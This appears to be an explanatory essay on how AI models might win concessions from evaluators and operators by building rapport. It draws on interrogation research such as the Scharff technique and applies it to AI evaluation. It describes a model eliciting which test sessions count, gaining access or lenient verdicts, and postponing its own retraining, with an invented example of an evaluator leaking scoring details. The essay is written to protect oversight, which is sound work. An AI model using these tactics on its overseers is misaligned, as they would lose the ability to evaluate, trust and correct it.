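# How AI systems could win concessions from their overseers by building rapport

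## What does it mean to win a concession through rapport?

An interaction has rapport when the parties feel attentive, friendly and in step with each other. People who are good at building rapport can often get others to share information or grant requests that they would refuse a stranger. Police interviewers and intelligence officers learn to build it. Language models, the AI systems that produce text in reply to text, now hold long conversations with the people who test and supervise them, so a model might be able to gain something from those people through conversation alone.

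Suppose an evaluator, who tests a model and reports on it, has worked with the same model every day for three weeks. She sets it tasks, reads its work, asks about its choices and gets patient, good-humoured answers. One afternoon, during a task, the model opens a file outside the folder she assigned to it. It explains that the file looked like part of the job. Her instructions were a little loose, so this could be true. She must mark the model "pass" or "fail". On the first morning she might have chosen "fail" and moved on. Now she hesitates, and she cannot easily tell whether she has learned something about this model in three weeks or has simply come to like dealing with it.

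An overseer is anyone who can judge, permit, restrict or change an AI system. Overseers include operators, who run a model day to day and grant or refuse its requests, as well as reviewers who check its work, raters who score its answers and managers who decide on release. A concession is something an overseer grants but would not have granted, given the same request and evidence, without rapport or a false story.

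### Leaking information and granting requests

Elicitation means drawing out information in conversation without making plain what one wants. The FBI's *Elicitation Techniques* also emphasizes that the collector gets information that is not readily available without raising suspicion that he is after specific facts. The source may not notice how much they have revealed. *Eliciting Intelligence Using the Scharff-Technique* (2014) reports an experiment in which sources interviewed indirectly revealed more new information than sources who were plainly asked open and specific questions, yet underestimated how much they had revealed.

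Compliance means doing what one is asked, whether or not one's beliefs have changed. Cialdini and Goldstein (2004), in *Social Influence*, define it as acquiescence to a request and add that the target always recognises that someone is urging a particular response. This recognition matters for oversight because a person can make a concession without it. An operator who gives a model access to a database knows she has made a decision and can record it. But an evaluator who mentions, while chatting about the week's schedule, that Thursday's session is the one that counts may never realise she decided anything.

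Pretexting is using an invented identity or story to get information or to get someone to act. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues methods of attack, gives an example of the second in *Pretexting*: someone dressed as a jogger runs on the spot by a building's entrance and pretends to look for an access card, hoping a person inside will open the door. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in *Pretexting* (2006), warned American consumers about a two-step version. A caller claims to be from a survey firm and asks a few questions, then uses the answers to pose as the victim in a call to their bank. US federal law forbids this. Con artists combine pretexting with rapport, but it is useful to distinguish them, because the jogger hardly needs rapport and an interviewer can build plenty of it without lying.

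### The dispute over the word "rapport"

The definition at the start draws on a model that the psychologists Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal proposed in 1990. Gabbert, Hope and colleagues, in *Exploring the Use of Rapport in Professional Information-Gathering Contexts*, call it the most influential in the literature. The model has three components: mutual attentiveness, positivity (friendliness and caring) and coordination (fluency and shared understanding). Positivity and attentiveness matter more early in an interaction, and coordination becomes more important later.

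Many researchers use "rapport" in other senses, and most don't say what they mean by it. Neequaye and Mac Giolla (2022), in *The Use of the Term Rapport in the Investigative Interviewing Literature*, collected 228 publications that discuss rapport in interviews for legal or security purposes. Only 32 defined the term, and they gave 22 different definitions. All 22 concerned the quality of the interaction between interviewer and interviewee, but they had no other attribute in common. Fifteen mentioned something positive such as warmth or harmony, nine something mutual, seven communication, seven a successful outcome, five trust and two respect.

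Official manuals also differ on what rapport is. The US Army's manual for intelligence collectors treats it as a condition in which the source has confidence in the collector and is willing to cooperate, whether because of friendliness, mutual gain or even fear. The British guidance for the PEACE model of police interviewing calls for an interviewer who is open, interested and approachable and who cares about the interviewee's welfare. An interrogator who frightens a prisoner into talking could therefore have built rapport by the American definition but not by the British one.

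Definitions of rapport that include a successful outcome are especially problematic. If cooperation is part of what "rapport" means, then "rapport produces cooperation" is true by definition, and no experiment could disprove it. Neequaye and Mac Giolla make a related objection to the broadest definition. If rapport is just the quality of the interaction, then to say that rapport matters to an interview is only to say that the quality of the interaction matters. They would prefer that researchers study trust, respect, or friendliness under those names.

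Not all of Neequaye and Mac Giolla's reviewers were persuaded, and the two respond at length in the article. Some reviewers thought it told people what they already knew. Others pointed out that "love" and "anxiety" are hard to define too. A stronger objection was that if study after study finds that building rapport gets people to disclose more, it may not matter what each research team meant by it. Neequaye and Mac Giolla reply that if two completely different medicines both relieved depression and doctors filed them as the same drug, patients might still get better, but nobody would understand why. The reply seems right, especially for anyone who wants to protect overseers, because protecting them depends on knowing which part of rapport wins the concession. A flatter tone would make a model safer if the cause is friendliness, but would achieve little if it is ease and long familiarity.

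Two experiments that Gabbert and colleagues describe both reported on "rapport" but had the interviewer do different things. In one, from 2002, the interviewer followed a script that called for a gentle voice, a relaxed posture and use of the interviewee's name. In the other, from 2014, the interviewer also used the name, but shared some personal information and then listened actively. A model that communicates only in writing could do most of what the 2014 interviewer did, but it has no direct counterpart for most of the 2002 script because it has no posture or tone of voice.

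Gabbert and colleagues also distinguish naturally occurring rapport from "professional rapport-building", the intentional use of certain behaviours that may or may not lead to genuine mutual rapport. The distinction is useful for AI because a model can produce these behaviours whether or not it feels any rapport itself. Researchers can still measure perceived rapport, which is the rapport the other party reports feeling, usually in a questionnaire.

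Many of the questionnaires used to measure rapport have not been fully tested. *Addressing current issues in assessing professional rapport* (Brouillard, Gabbert and Scott, 2024) found 126 measures of rapport in 111 articles. Research teams had newly written or altered 81 of these, and had not fully checked whether 71 of the 81 measured what they should. The review set a demanding standard, so some of the 71 may be adequate. Only one study had compared different people's ratings of the same interview. The suspect, the second interviewer and an outside observer broadly agreed about how much rapport there was, but the lead interviewer did not agree with them. This is only one study, but it is a reason to be careful with an evaluator's own account of how close she has become to a model.

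Researchers still disagree about how to define rapport. In *Why Rapport Seems Challenging to Define*, Neequaye (2023) looked at the 19 most recent publications and found that about half gave no single definition and the rest all gave different ones. He suggests that the field simply agree on one. In *Development and validation of the Rapport-Pro for investigative information-gathering contexts*, Brouillard, Gabbert and Scott (2025) offered a new 26-item questionnaire with five components, one of which is being professional. They have tested it with online participants who watched videos of mock interviews, but not with people who took part in one.

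Trust is the attribute most worth keeping separate from rapport. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes an experiment in which participants had a simulated job interview over a chat interface. Participants disclosed less sensitive information when the interviewer seemed untrustworthy. Whether the interviewer tried to build rapport made no significant difference, though CREST also reports that rapport tends to raise disclosure in other settings. A researcher who counted trust as part of rapport could have concluded from the same interviews that rapport increases disclosure.

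### What an overseer can concede

The concessions open to an overseer fall under four heads.

- Information about the test. The evaluator lets slip which sessions count, how she scores them or what she is looking for. A model could then behave well exactly where it matters, and the result would reveal little about its behaviour anywhere else.
- Permission or access. An operator approves a tool, a password, a connection to the internet or a longer stretch of unsupervised work.
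- A lenient judgement. The evaluator ticks "pass", or a reviewer writes "minor" where "serious" was the better word.
- A change in how people treat the model. A manager postpones a retraining, lifts a restriction or argues in a meeting against withdrawing the model from use.

Leaking information usually counts as elicitation, and granting permission counts as compliance. Leniency is harder to classify because it can occur when nobody has asked for anything. Cialdini and Goldstein's definition of compliance includes responses to implicit requests, such as a political advertisement that praises a candidate without mentioning voting. But under that definition the target must still know that someone is urging her, and the evaluator with her two boxes may not feel urged at all.

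### The stranger test

An AI system wins a concession through rapport when its overseer grants a request that she would have refused from a stranger with the same evidence. If she would have granted it to a stranger too, the decision was an ordinary one, however pleasant the conversation was.

The words "on the same evidence" matter because three weeks of working with a model give an evaluator knowledge as well as a liking for it. She may remember that two other models opened the same file last week, and that her own setup script had given it a misleading label. If she writes this down, and a colleague who has never interacted with the model reads her note and the transcript and also ticks "pass", then the model got the benefit of the doubt for a good reason and oversight worked as it should. It would be different if the only reason she could write down were that the model has always seemed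 so conscientious. Her colleague would want to see the sessions that gave her that impression. The test is about why she granted the benefit of the doubt, so a verdict that rapport produced is a concession even if it happens to be correct.

If an AI tells a false story to get access, the comparison has to be with a stranger who brings only the true facts. A stranger who told the same lie might well get the same access, so the lie cannot count as evidence. This matters because models have occasionally tried to deceive people who could refuse them something.

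Brief contact can also be enough to stop someone being a stranger. In experiments that Cialdini and Goldstein review, spending a short time in someone's presence, with no interaction, substantially increased compliance with that person's request, though nearly all the participants were women and the effect may be weaker in men. In other experiments, a short, trivial exchange before the request raised compliance more than a one-sided greeting did. The proposed explanation is that people follow a rule of thumb, "help those you like", which normally serves them well among friends, and that small cues of friendship trigger it with strangers too. So the right stand-in is a person with no previous contact at all, and even a colleague who has chatted with the model for ten minutes is a doubtful choice. Research on flattery gives some reason to think an outsider's view is useful, because the targets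 of flattery judge the flatterer more favourably than onlookers do.

### How experiments put the test into practice

The evaluator cannot forget the model and decide again, so for a single decision the answer to the stranger test is always partly a guess. Researchers can get better evidence from groups by running a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people by chance to a treatment or a control group and compares the results. For example, 200 reviewers could receive the same borderline transcript, with a coin toss deciding whether each one first spends an hour in friendly conversation with the model. Chance spreads strict and lenient reviewers roughly evenly across the two groups, so if the group that chatted passes the transcript clearly more often, the conversation is the likely cause.

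Observational studies don't assign people to conditions at random. A researcher might rate recordings of real police interviews and find more disclosure where there was more rapport, but the suspects who had already decided to talk may also have been easier to get on with. Of the 35 studies of rapport and disclosure that Gabbert and colleagues mapped, 17 were experiments, nine were observational, seven were surveys and two used mixed methods. About half of these studies therefore cannot, on their own, establish whether rapport caused the disclosure.

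A field experiment makes the comparison in ordinary life, often among people who do not know that they are in a study. Cialdini and Goldstein describe one in which researchers in Poland left cards on illegally parked cars. Some drivers found a fake parking ticket under the windscreen wiper, some found an advertisement there that looked like a ticket until they picked it up, and others found the advertisement on the door. Drivers who found the advertisement under the wiper, and so had a fright followed by relief, were the most likely to agree to a request afterwards. Field experiments capture real behaviour, but researchers have less control over what else might influence it.

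An effect size measures how big a difference is, not whether it is "statistically significant", meaning larger than chance alone would readily produce. For quantities such as the number of details a person reveals, the usual measure is Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individuals around their group's average). If one group reveals 20 details on average and the other 16, with a standard deviation of 8, then *d* = (20 − 16) / 8 = 0.5. Assuming the scores follow a bell curve, about 69% of the first group would then score above the second group's average. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

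For yes-or-no outcomes, the simplest measure is the difference in percentage points. If 30 in 100 people grant a request after small talk and 20 in 100 grant it without small talk, the difference is 10 points. Some researchers report the same result as an odds ratio, (30/70) / (20/80), or about 1.7, which can make the effect seem larger than it is. Observational studies often report a correlation, *r*, which ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation.

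A small study can easily miss a real effect, so "no significant difference", as in the chat-based job interview, does not show that there is no effect. The conventional labels also don't show how much an effect matters in practice. A small shift towards leniency could change the verdict on a file that a model opened under loosely worded instructions, even though it would not change clear passes or clear failures.

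## Do people disclose more to an interviewer they get on with?

Most research suggests that they do. In October 2017, Gabbert and colleagues searched five databases for studies of rapport and disclosure among adults, and asked other researchers for unpublished work. Of the 35 studies that met their criteria, 32 fully or partly supported the idea that rapport increases disclosure.

Twenty-eight of the 35 studies came from criminal justice, and 21 involved suspects or intelligence sources, who often have reasons to keep quiet. The interviewers relied mainly on words. They used active listening in 23 studies, showed a personal interest in 18, used self-disclosure (sharing something about themselves) in 14 and showed empathy in 13, but used smiling in only five.

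A tally like this shows the direction of the findings but not the size of the effects. Gabbert and colleagues did not do a meta-analysis, which would combine the results into one estimate, and they counted partial support alongside full support. In one 2011 experiment, for example, rapport made witnesses more accurate when they answered open questions but not when they answered more specific ones. The most striking figure in the review comes from recordings of real suspect interviews. Interviewers skilled at building and maintaining rapport were five times more likely to get a good outcome, such as a comprehensive account or a full confession. Some of this difference may arise because it is easier to look skilled with a suspect who wants to talk.

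Three studies went against the trend. In one, suspects from "high-context" cultures, where people tend to leave more unsaid, responded to active listening by refusing to give information. In another, investigators often tried to build rapport in real interrogations, but their attempts were not significantly related to whether suspects confessed. The third, which is the hardest to reconcile with the theory, compared a friendly, cooperative interview with one that the researchers expected to make people anxious. Participants reported high rapport in both, but disclosed more in the one meant to make them anxious.

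Many of the experiments also compare interviewers who build rapport with unpleasant ones. Nahouli, Dando and colleagues (2021), in *Rapport building and witness memory*, describe one experiment in which some of the interviewers who were supposed not to build rapport were forceful and abrupt, and another in which the interviewer was indifferent, unemotional and unfriendly. People may well tell less to someone like that, but the right comparison for the stranger test is an ordinary stranger.

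### Training investigators to build rapport

In *Evaluating the benefits of a rapport-based approach to investigative interviews*, Brimbal, Meissner and colleagues (2021) trained 67 federal, state and local law enforcement investigators. They taught productive questioning, which invites a full account; "conversational rapport", such as showing empathy and leaving interviewees free to decide what to say; and "relational" tactics for forming a connection with them.

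The investigators interviewed 125 people, some before the training and some after. These interviewees were semi-cooperative, meaning they would share some information but not all of it. That makes them a reasonable stand-in for an evaluator who is happy to chat with a model but should not tell it how she scores its work. The researchers coded the interviews for the tactics the investigators used and the information they obtained. The interviewees also answered a questionnaire about the interviewer and their own decision to cooperate.

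After the training, investigators used all three kinds of tactic significantly more. To connect the tactics with disclosure, the researchers used structural equation modelling, a statistical method that estimates several linked relationships at once. The chain they had in mind was:

training → tactics → perceived rapport and trust → cooperation → disclosure

Investigators who used more of the tactics received higher ratings for rapport and trust, and the tactics were indirectly associated with cooperation and disclosure through those ratings.

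Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a 5-Day Training on Science-Based Methods of Interrogation*, found something similar in recordings that 90 investigators submitted before and after a course. The methods it taught, which included building rapport, were associated with more cooperation and disclosure, while accusatorial methods were associated with less of both. Investigators might have done better the second time simply through practice. The larger difficulty concerns the steps between an interviewer's methods and a person's disclosure.

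### Why an indirect effect does not show that rapport is the cause

If the tactics raise perceived rapport by *a* points, and each extra point goes with *b* more details, then the indirect effect is *a* × *b* details. Researchers can control *a* by deciding who uses the tactics, but they can't control *b* because they can't randomly assign interviewees to feel rapport.

People who talk more may also give higher rapport ratings. In the invented figures below, a talkative person always discloses ten more details than a quiet one and rates rapport one point higher, while the interviewer's warmth raises the ratings but has no effect on disclosure.

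| Interviewer | Interviewee | Rapport rating | Details disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Quiet | 3 | 10 |
| Plain | Talkative | 4 | 20 |
| Warm | Quiet | 4 | 10 |
| Warm | Talkative | 5 | 20 |

Warmth raises the average rating from 3.5 to 4.5, so *a* = 1. With either interviewer, the person who gives the higher rating discloses ten more details, so *b* = 10. The indirect effect is *a* × *b*, or ten details. But both interviewers obtained 15 details on average, so the total effect of warmth is zero, and the analysis must also include a "direct effect" of minus ten.

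Talkativeness is not the only thing that could link rapport to disclosure without rapport being the cause. Interviewees in the training study judged the interviewer after they had talked, and a person who has just disclosed a lot may conclude that they got on well. The investigators had also learned to ask better questions, which could draw out more information and make a better impression, even if the impression itself had no effect on disclosure.

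The chain could still be right. It is a sensible account of how rapport might work, and the data fit it, but they would also fit several cases in which it is false. A randomised experiment that counts what people disclose gives better evidence that friendly behaviour increases disclosure, though it would not establish whether this happens because people feel rapport.

### Recordings of terrorism suspects and informants

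Alison and colleagues (2013) studied 418 interviews with terrorism suspects in the UK. They coded the interviews with ORBIT (Observing Rapport-Based Interpersonal Techniques), a scheme they had developed from research on counselling. One part of ORBIT covers skills from motivational interviewing, a counselling style that relies on empathy and respect for the client's autonomy. For example, coders rated how hard the interviewer tried to understand the detainee's perspective. Another part covers adaptive and maladaptive ways people behave towards each other. The coders then counted the "yield", which *An Economic Evaluation of the Impact of Using Rapport-Based Interviewing Approaches* defines as information of evidential value.

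Nunan, Stanier and colleagues (2020) summarise the results in *The impact of rapport on intelligence yield*. When interviewers used more of the counselling skills, suspects behaved more adaptively, which was associated with a higher yield. Even a little maladaptive behaviour from the interviewer was associated with a lower one. A study published the following year found that suspects made less use of tactics such as answering "no comment" or claiming to have forgotten when the interviewer's style was rapport-based. These were real suspects with a great deal to lose, and laboratory studies can't reproduce those stakes. But as in other observational studies, the suspects' behaviour could also have affected how the interviewers behaved.

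Nunan and colleagues measured a similar association in 105 phone calls between police handlers and their informants. The calls averaged seven minutes and involved seven handlers and seven informants in one English force. The researchers counted everything each handler said that showed attention, positivity or coordination, and every relevant detail the informant gave. Overall rapport correlated with the number of details at 0.69. The correlation was 0.83 for attention, 0.21 for coordination and 0.19 for positivity, though the result for positivity fell just short of statistical significance.

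A correlation of 0.83 is very high for research of this kind, and the way the researchers measured attention can explain some of it. "Attention" included saying "uh-huh", repeating back what the informant had said and asking follow-up questions. An informant with more to report gives the handler more to respond to. Since the researchers used totals for each call, a long call would tend to score highly on both measures. Follow-up questions also produce details whether or not anyone feels rapport.

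The weak result for positivity is more informative, because longer calls also leave more time for friendly remarks. An earlier analysis of 82 interviews with suspects in sexual offence cases also found that attention and coordination were associated with more information, while positivity was not. Nunan and colleagues suggest that friendliness may matter less once people know each other, as these handlers and informants did. If so, a model's friendliness would influence an evaluator more in their first session than in their third week together.

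### Liking, similarity and kept promises

Experiments that vary one component of rapport at a time give better evidence of what causes disclosure, and their results are mixed. Hwang and Matsumoto (2020), in *The effects of liking on informational elements in investigative interviews*, asked 159 people either to steal a cheque and lie about it or just to look at it and tell the truth. Some interviewers nodded, smiled and said "mm-hmm", about 33 times per interview on average. Others asked the same questions but stayed neutral and did almost none of this.

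Truth-tellers gave the encouraging interviewers fewer relevant details, 13.8 on average compared with 16.8. Liars gave about the same number either way (3.8 and 3.3). Hwang and Matsumoto suggest that truth-tellers who meet with smiles feel that the interviewer believes them, so they make less effort to persuade. That is plausible, but a similar gap appeared in statements that the participants wrote alone before the main interview, after only a brief identity check and a few basic questions. Such brief contact seems unlikely to account for the whole difference, and chance may have contributed.

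The same experiment also shows how indirect effects can mislead. Interviewees reported no more rapport with smiling interviewers than with neutral ones. The interviewers, however, reported more rapport when they smiled and nodded, and their higher ratings were associated with more details from interviewees. The analysis therefore produced a positive indirect effect of liking through rapport, even though truth-tellers had disclosed less to the interviewers who smiled. The invented table has a similar pattern. An interviewer who has just heard a full account is likely to feel that the conversation went well.

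Stressing similarity worked better. Palo Alto University's *The virtue of similarity* summarises a 2019 experiment in which 116 students each worked on a quiz with a partner who was secretly part of the research team. The partner talked about her difficult semester, then cheated. An interviewer later told some students that they seemed honest and accountable, "like" the interviewer, and told others that their honesty contrasted with the partner's behaviour. Some students heard both messages and some heard neither.

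Students felt more rapport when the interviewer had described them as similar. This had a positive indirect effect on how much they disclosed, through their decision to cooperate. Students disclosed less when the interviewer tried to turn them against the partner, especially if they felt sorry for her. The experiment randomly assigned the tactics but not the rapport, so the objection to indirect effects applies here too. The comparison was also flawed. Only the interviews with at least one of the two messages began with small talk, so small talk may explain some of the effect attributed to similarity.

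In another experiment that CREST describes, interviewers and participants looked for things they had in common and talked about them. This created a sense of connection, improved cooperation and led participants to share more relevant information.

An interviewer can earn trust through conduct as well as conversation. CREST also reports an experiment that compared two ways of doing this. Some interviewers promised to do something for the person playing the source, such as fetching their phone, and then did it. Others made themselves vulnerable by trusting the source with a key to a toilet near valuable equipment. Keeping the promise increased trust, cooperation and disclosure. Handing over the key did not affect trust, perhaps because it means little to someone who does not need the toilet. A model that reliably does what it says it will do is also keeping promises, and an overseer has good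 reason to value that record when she judges the model's work. But the record does not justify telling the model which sessions count.

### Feeling more rapport and disclosing more

In *The effects of rapport building on information disclosure in virtual interviews*, Dion Larivière, Crough and Eastwood (2023) measured both rapport and disclosure in one experiment. They showed 94 people a sex education video, then questioned them about it in a live online interview. With some people, the interviewer smiled, showed empathy and treated them as individuals. With others, the interviewer spoke in a flat tone, did not smile and kept the conversation impersonal.

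The rapport group rated rapport much higher than the other group did (*d* = 1.47). If scores follow a bell curve, about 93% of the rapport group would have given a higher rating than the other group's average. The effect was smaller on how much people said (*d* = 0.85) and smallest on the number of accurate details (*d* = 0.42), where about 66% of the rapport group would have exceeded the other group's average. The estimate of 0.42 is uncertain because there were so few participants. If the groups were equal in size, the plausible range runs from roughly zero to 0.8.

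So the interviewer changed how people felt far more than what they revealed, and some of the extra talk revealed nothing more. Using a flat interviewer as the comparison probably exaggerated all three effects, which might have been smaller with an ordinary, polite one.

The effect on disclosure is not always proportional to the effect on feelings. In *How multiple interviews and interview framing influence the development and maintenance of rapport* (2023), researchers at Lancaster University had students cheat at a puzzle, and also prepare to pretend that they had played a board game. An interviewer then questioned them about both. She began either by accusing them of lying and suggesting excuses, or by treating them with respect and explaining that she wanted to gather information. After this opening, she asked everyone the same questions.

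Students whose interviews opened respectfully disclosed 209 details on average, compared with 131 for those whose interviews opened with an accusation (*d* = 0.95). Their ratings of rapport differed less, at 3.65 and 3.35 out of 5 (*d* = 0.65). In the virtual interviews, the effect on rapport was larger than the effect on disclosure.

The students came back two to five days later and met the same interviewer, who this time went straight to the questions. Rapport held steady at 3.65 in the respectful group and rose to 3.60 in the other. Disclosure fell to 122 details in the respectful group and 91 in the other. The students had already told their stories once, which may fully explain the drop. Still, disclosure fell without rapport falling, so asking an evaluator how well she gets on with a model would be a poor way to find out how much she has told it.

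### What carries over to text

A model that communicates in writing cannot smile, nod or soften its voice, and these may be the parts of rapport that matter most in person. Nahouli and colleagues tested them separately from friendly words. They showed 80 adults a short film of a bar fight. A day later, one man interviewed all of them, and with each person he used friendly words, friendly body language and tone, both, or neither.

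Friendly body language and tone raised the average number of correct details from 61.5 to 69.9 (*d* of about 0.7), with no significant increase in errors. Friendly words did not raise it, and they were associated with lower accuracy in people's first, uninterrupted account (84% compared with 88%). People rated the interviewer's friendliness 2.6 out of 5 when he used only friendly words, 2.3 when he used neither friendly words nor friendly body language, and 4.3 when he used only friendly body language. The difference between 2.6 and 2.3 was not significant.

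This result may be less reassuring about chatbots than it first appears. The interviewer who used only friendly words asked people about their lives in a monotone, sitting upright and making little or no eye contact, and that awkwardness may have spoiled the effect. Someone reading a friendly message in a chat window sees no blank face to contradict it. The witnesses also had nothing to hide, so the experiment mostly tests memory, whereas an overseer who lets something slip usually already knew it and should have kept it to herself.

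In a study described by CREST, researchers interviewed 131 people in person or by Skype chat after they had experienced a mock crime in virtual reality. Those interviewed by chat felt less rapport on three of five measures: the interviewer's attentiveness, trust and respect, and expertise. But they felt just as much ease and connection, and gave as many details about the crime, with the same overall accuracy. People interviewed face to face gave more peripheral details, but also more wrong ones, possibly because they felt more pressure to come up with something.

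The previous experiment compared two ways of communicating and did not test rapport against no rapport. CREST's *Eliciting information in online interactions* describes one that did, by Lorraine Hope and her team. They asked 198 people to play an intelligence source whose friend John was becoming involved in right-wing extremism. The role gave them reasons both to help the authorities and to protect John. An interviewer then questioned them by written chat.

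In the control group, the interviewer was business-like and asked direct questions. In the most successful rapport-based version, the interviewer also asked questions, but was friendly, echoed the source's words, acknowledged that the subject was difficult and made clear that answering was a choice. Sources interviewed this way gave significantly more correct information than the control group. Another rapport-based version, which drew on the Scharff technique and asked sources to confirm or deny claims, worked less well.

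This is the best evidence here that building rapport can work through text alone, with people who are holding something back. The comparison is also fairer than most because the control interviewer was civil. But rapport may not explain the whole effect, because the successful interviewers also asked two extra follow-up questions early on and told the sources that their role was to provide the information.

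By contrast, building rapport made no significant difference to how much people disclosed in the chat-based job interview described earlier. CREST suggests that people do not expect a job interviewer to be especially friendly, so they may not mind if one isn't. An evaluator who thinks of her sessions with a model as work might be similarly indifferent to its small talk.

Text also makes it easier to hold back. Hope's team found that people in the chat could fairly easily ignore a prompt or answer vaguely, without the social pressure of someone sitting opposite. Some sources pretended not to know the answer, changed the subject or reworded old information. Others offered only what they thought the interviewer already knew.

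## How can people be led to reveal more than they realise?

People who offer only what they think an interviewer already knows can still reveal a lot, because they may be wrong about what the interviewer knows. Hanns Scharff, who interrogated captured Allied airmen for the German air force in the Second World War, based his method on encouraging this mistake.

Scharff was a businessman in Johannesburg. He was on holiday in his native Germany when war broke out, and the army drafted him. After several transfers, he became an interrogator without any formal training. Granhag, Kleinman and Oleszkiewicz write in *The Scharff Technique* (2016) that he interrogated more than 500 American and British fighter pilots. One of them, Colonel Hubert Zemke, was sure afterwards that Scharff had learned something from him, but had no idea what.

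Pacific Standard's *The Nazi Interrogator Who Revealed the Value of Kindness* describes how Scharff learned from a captured pilot why American tracer bullets were leaving white smoke instead of red, which German commanders had wanted to find out. After sharing his wife's baking with the pilot and taking him for a walk in the countryside, Scharff suggested that the cause was a chemical shortage. The pilot corrected him, explaining that the white smoke warned pilots they would soon run out of ammunition. According to CREST, Scharff later told the Pentagon that a pilot would never answer a direct question about whether his plane had carried bombs, but would probably give the answer away in ordinary conversation "without even knowing what he said".

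Stories like these can't show whether Scharff's method works better than any other. So Pär Anders Granhag, Simon Oleszkiewicz and their colleagues, many of them at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, reconstructed a set of his tactics. They call it the Scharff technique and have tested it in experiments.

### The five tactics

Scharff began by watching his colleagues question prisoners. May (2017), in *Eliciting Information from Sources and Suspects*, explains that he worked out how the prisoners resisted and then designed his own approach around it. Prisoners tried to say little. They tried to work out what the interrogator wanted, so that they could hold it back. And they saw no point in hiding what he already knew. The reconstructed technique has five tactics:

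- Be friendly. The interviewer keeps the conversation pleasant and respectful, so that the source feels comfortable enough to go on talking.
- Don't press for information. The interviewer tells stories and leaves openings for the source to fill. A direct question would show her what he wants to know, and also that he doesn't know it yet.
- Appear to know everything already. The interviewer starts by recounting what he does know, in detail. A source who wants to seem cooperative can't just repeat it, so she has to add something. She may also assume that he knows more than he has said, and see no point in holding the rest back.
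- Offer claims to confirm or deny. If the interviewer has heard that an attack will happen at either a station or a shopping mall, he mentions the mall and waits. Saying "yes" feels less like helping him than answering the question "Where will it happen?"
- Ignore new information. The interviewer treats anything new as unimportant or already known, so the source doesn't notice that she has told him something useful.

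An interviewer who wants to appear to know everything probably does better not to say so. Scharff used to announce that he already had most of the important information. In two experiments with 60 people each, May compared this opening with one in which the interviewer simply started to recount what he knew. In one experiment, people who heard no announcement thought the interviewer knew more, and in the other, they made less effort to find gaps in his knowledge. Two other measures showed no difference, so the evidence is mixed, but it makes sense that claiming to know everything would prompt people to check.

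### How the researchers test the technique

In a typical trial, the participant plays a source who knows about a group's planned terrorist attack. She needs help from the police, so she has to tell them something, but she has ties to the group and doesn't want to tell them too much. In the version Pacific Standard describes, participants had 35 facts in front of them during a phone call, and the interviewer already knew a dozen of these. The researchers told participants that their pay would depend on how well they struck this balance. Since participants could look up the facts at any time, the trial tested what they chose to say rather than their memory.

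For comparison, other participants face the direct approach, in which the interviewer plainly asks open and specific questions. The researchers then measure three things.

The first is how much new information the source revealed. Coders go through the interview and count the facts that were new to the interviewer.

The second is how much the source thinks she revealed. In most of the trials, she fills in two checklists, one for the facts she believes she mentioned and one for the facts she believes the interviewer already knew. The facts she ticks only on the first list are the ones she thinks were new to him.

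The third is whether she could tell what the interviewer wanted. She rates how easy this was to tell, and in some trials she also lists what she thinks he wanted.

The first two measures can give different results, as in this invented example. An evaluator is chatting with a model that already knows its test will end this week. The model mentions this, then adds that Thursday's session must be the one that counts. The evaluator agrees with both remarks and says that a colleague will score the session and that Friday is only for writing up the results. The model then goes back to discussing its code.

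| What the evaluator confirmed or said | Did the model already know it? | Does she think the model already knew it? |
|---|---|---|
| The test ends this week | Yes | Yes |
| Thursday's session counts | No | Yes |
| A colleague will score it | No | Yes |
| Friday is for writing up | No | No |

The evaluator revealed three new facts but thinks she revealed one. If asked about the model's aim, she might say it was just making conversation. She remembers the whole exchange, including the part about Thursday, but she believes the model already had that information. A source in the experiments can likewise underestimate what she revealed because she is wrong about what the interviewer knew.

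### Results with volunteers

*Eliciting intelligence from sources*, the first test of the Scharff technique, assigned 93 participants to be interviewed with the technique, with open questions only or with specific questions only. All three groups revealed about the same amount of new information. But participants interviewed with the Scharff technique found it harder to tell what the interviewer wanted, and they wrongly believed that they had revealed less than people who were asked specific questions. The open-question group made the same mistake, so avoiding specific questions may account for some of the effect.

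According to May, the researchers who ran this first test thought it showed no gain because the interviewer had mixed the story and the claims together in a disorganised way. In later trials, the interviewer recounted everything he knew before making his claims. *Eliciting human intelligence* (Oleszkiewicz, 2016) reports three of these trials, with 60, 119 and 200 participants. In each one, a version of the Scharff technique drew out more new information than the direct approach. Sources interviewed with the technique underestimated how much new information they had revealed. In the trials with 60 and 119 participants, those interviewed with the direct approach overestimated it.

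The sources overestimated how much new information they gave because an interviewer who asks a lot of questions and says nothing about what he knows seems to know very little. A source who tells him something already in his file will count it as new.

The trial with 200 participants varied how willing the sources were to cooperate and how much they could reveal. The technique's advantage was clearest with the less willing sources. This fits the theory, since a source who is glad to help will answer a direct question anyway.

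The interviewer can make correct claims for the source to confirm, or incorrect ones for the source to correct, as the pilot did with the tracer bullets. Correct claims worked better. *Eliciting Intelligence Using the Scharff-Technique* reports a trial with 90 participants in which correct claims hid the interviewer's aims better than incorrect ones did. In Oleszkiewicz's trial, 119 participants met the interviewer face to face and were free to lie. Correct claims alone drew out more new information than a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. However, the researchers had written the claims and knew which were true. An interviewer who can't tell whether the target is the station or the mall will sometimes guess wrong, so he would probably get results closer to those from the mixture.

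May's own trial, with another 93 participants, helps separate the effects of the claims and the story. Sources again revealed more under the Scharff technique than under the direct approach. The claims drew out more than specific questions, but only when the interviewer made them before his first open question, perhaps because sources were keen to contribute at the first chance. Sources also overestimated how much the interviewer knew, mainly about the facts he had used in his claims. Recounting what he knew encouraged them to add new details, but did little on its own to make them think he knew more than he had said.

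Evaluators often talk to the same model many times, so it matters whether the technique keeps working. Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Kleinman had 66 students play a source who expected several interviews. Each student was interviewed three times, half of them with the Scharff technique and half with the direct approach. *Gathering human intelligence via repeated interviewing* reports that the Scharff technique drew out significantly more new information in total. Sources again tended to underestimate what they had revealed, but the difference was not statistically significant.

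People who share a secret may also misjudge how much the others have revealed. In another trial, 180 participants worked in groups of three that held information about a planned attack, and an interviewer then questioned each person alone. The Scharff technique produced no more new information than the direct approach, but people interviewed with it underestimated how much they had revealed themselves and overestimated how much the other two had. If members of an evaluation team made the same mistake, each might see little harm in confirming something she thought a colleague had already revealed.

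In *A meta‐analytic review of experimental tests of the interrogation technique*, Luke (2020) combined the experiments and concluded that the technique draws out more new information, makes the interviewer seem more knowledgeable and leads people to underestimate how much they have revealed.

### Results with police handlers and military officers

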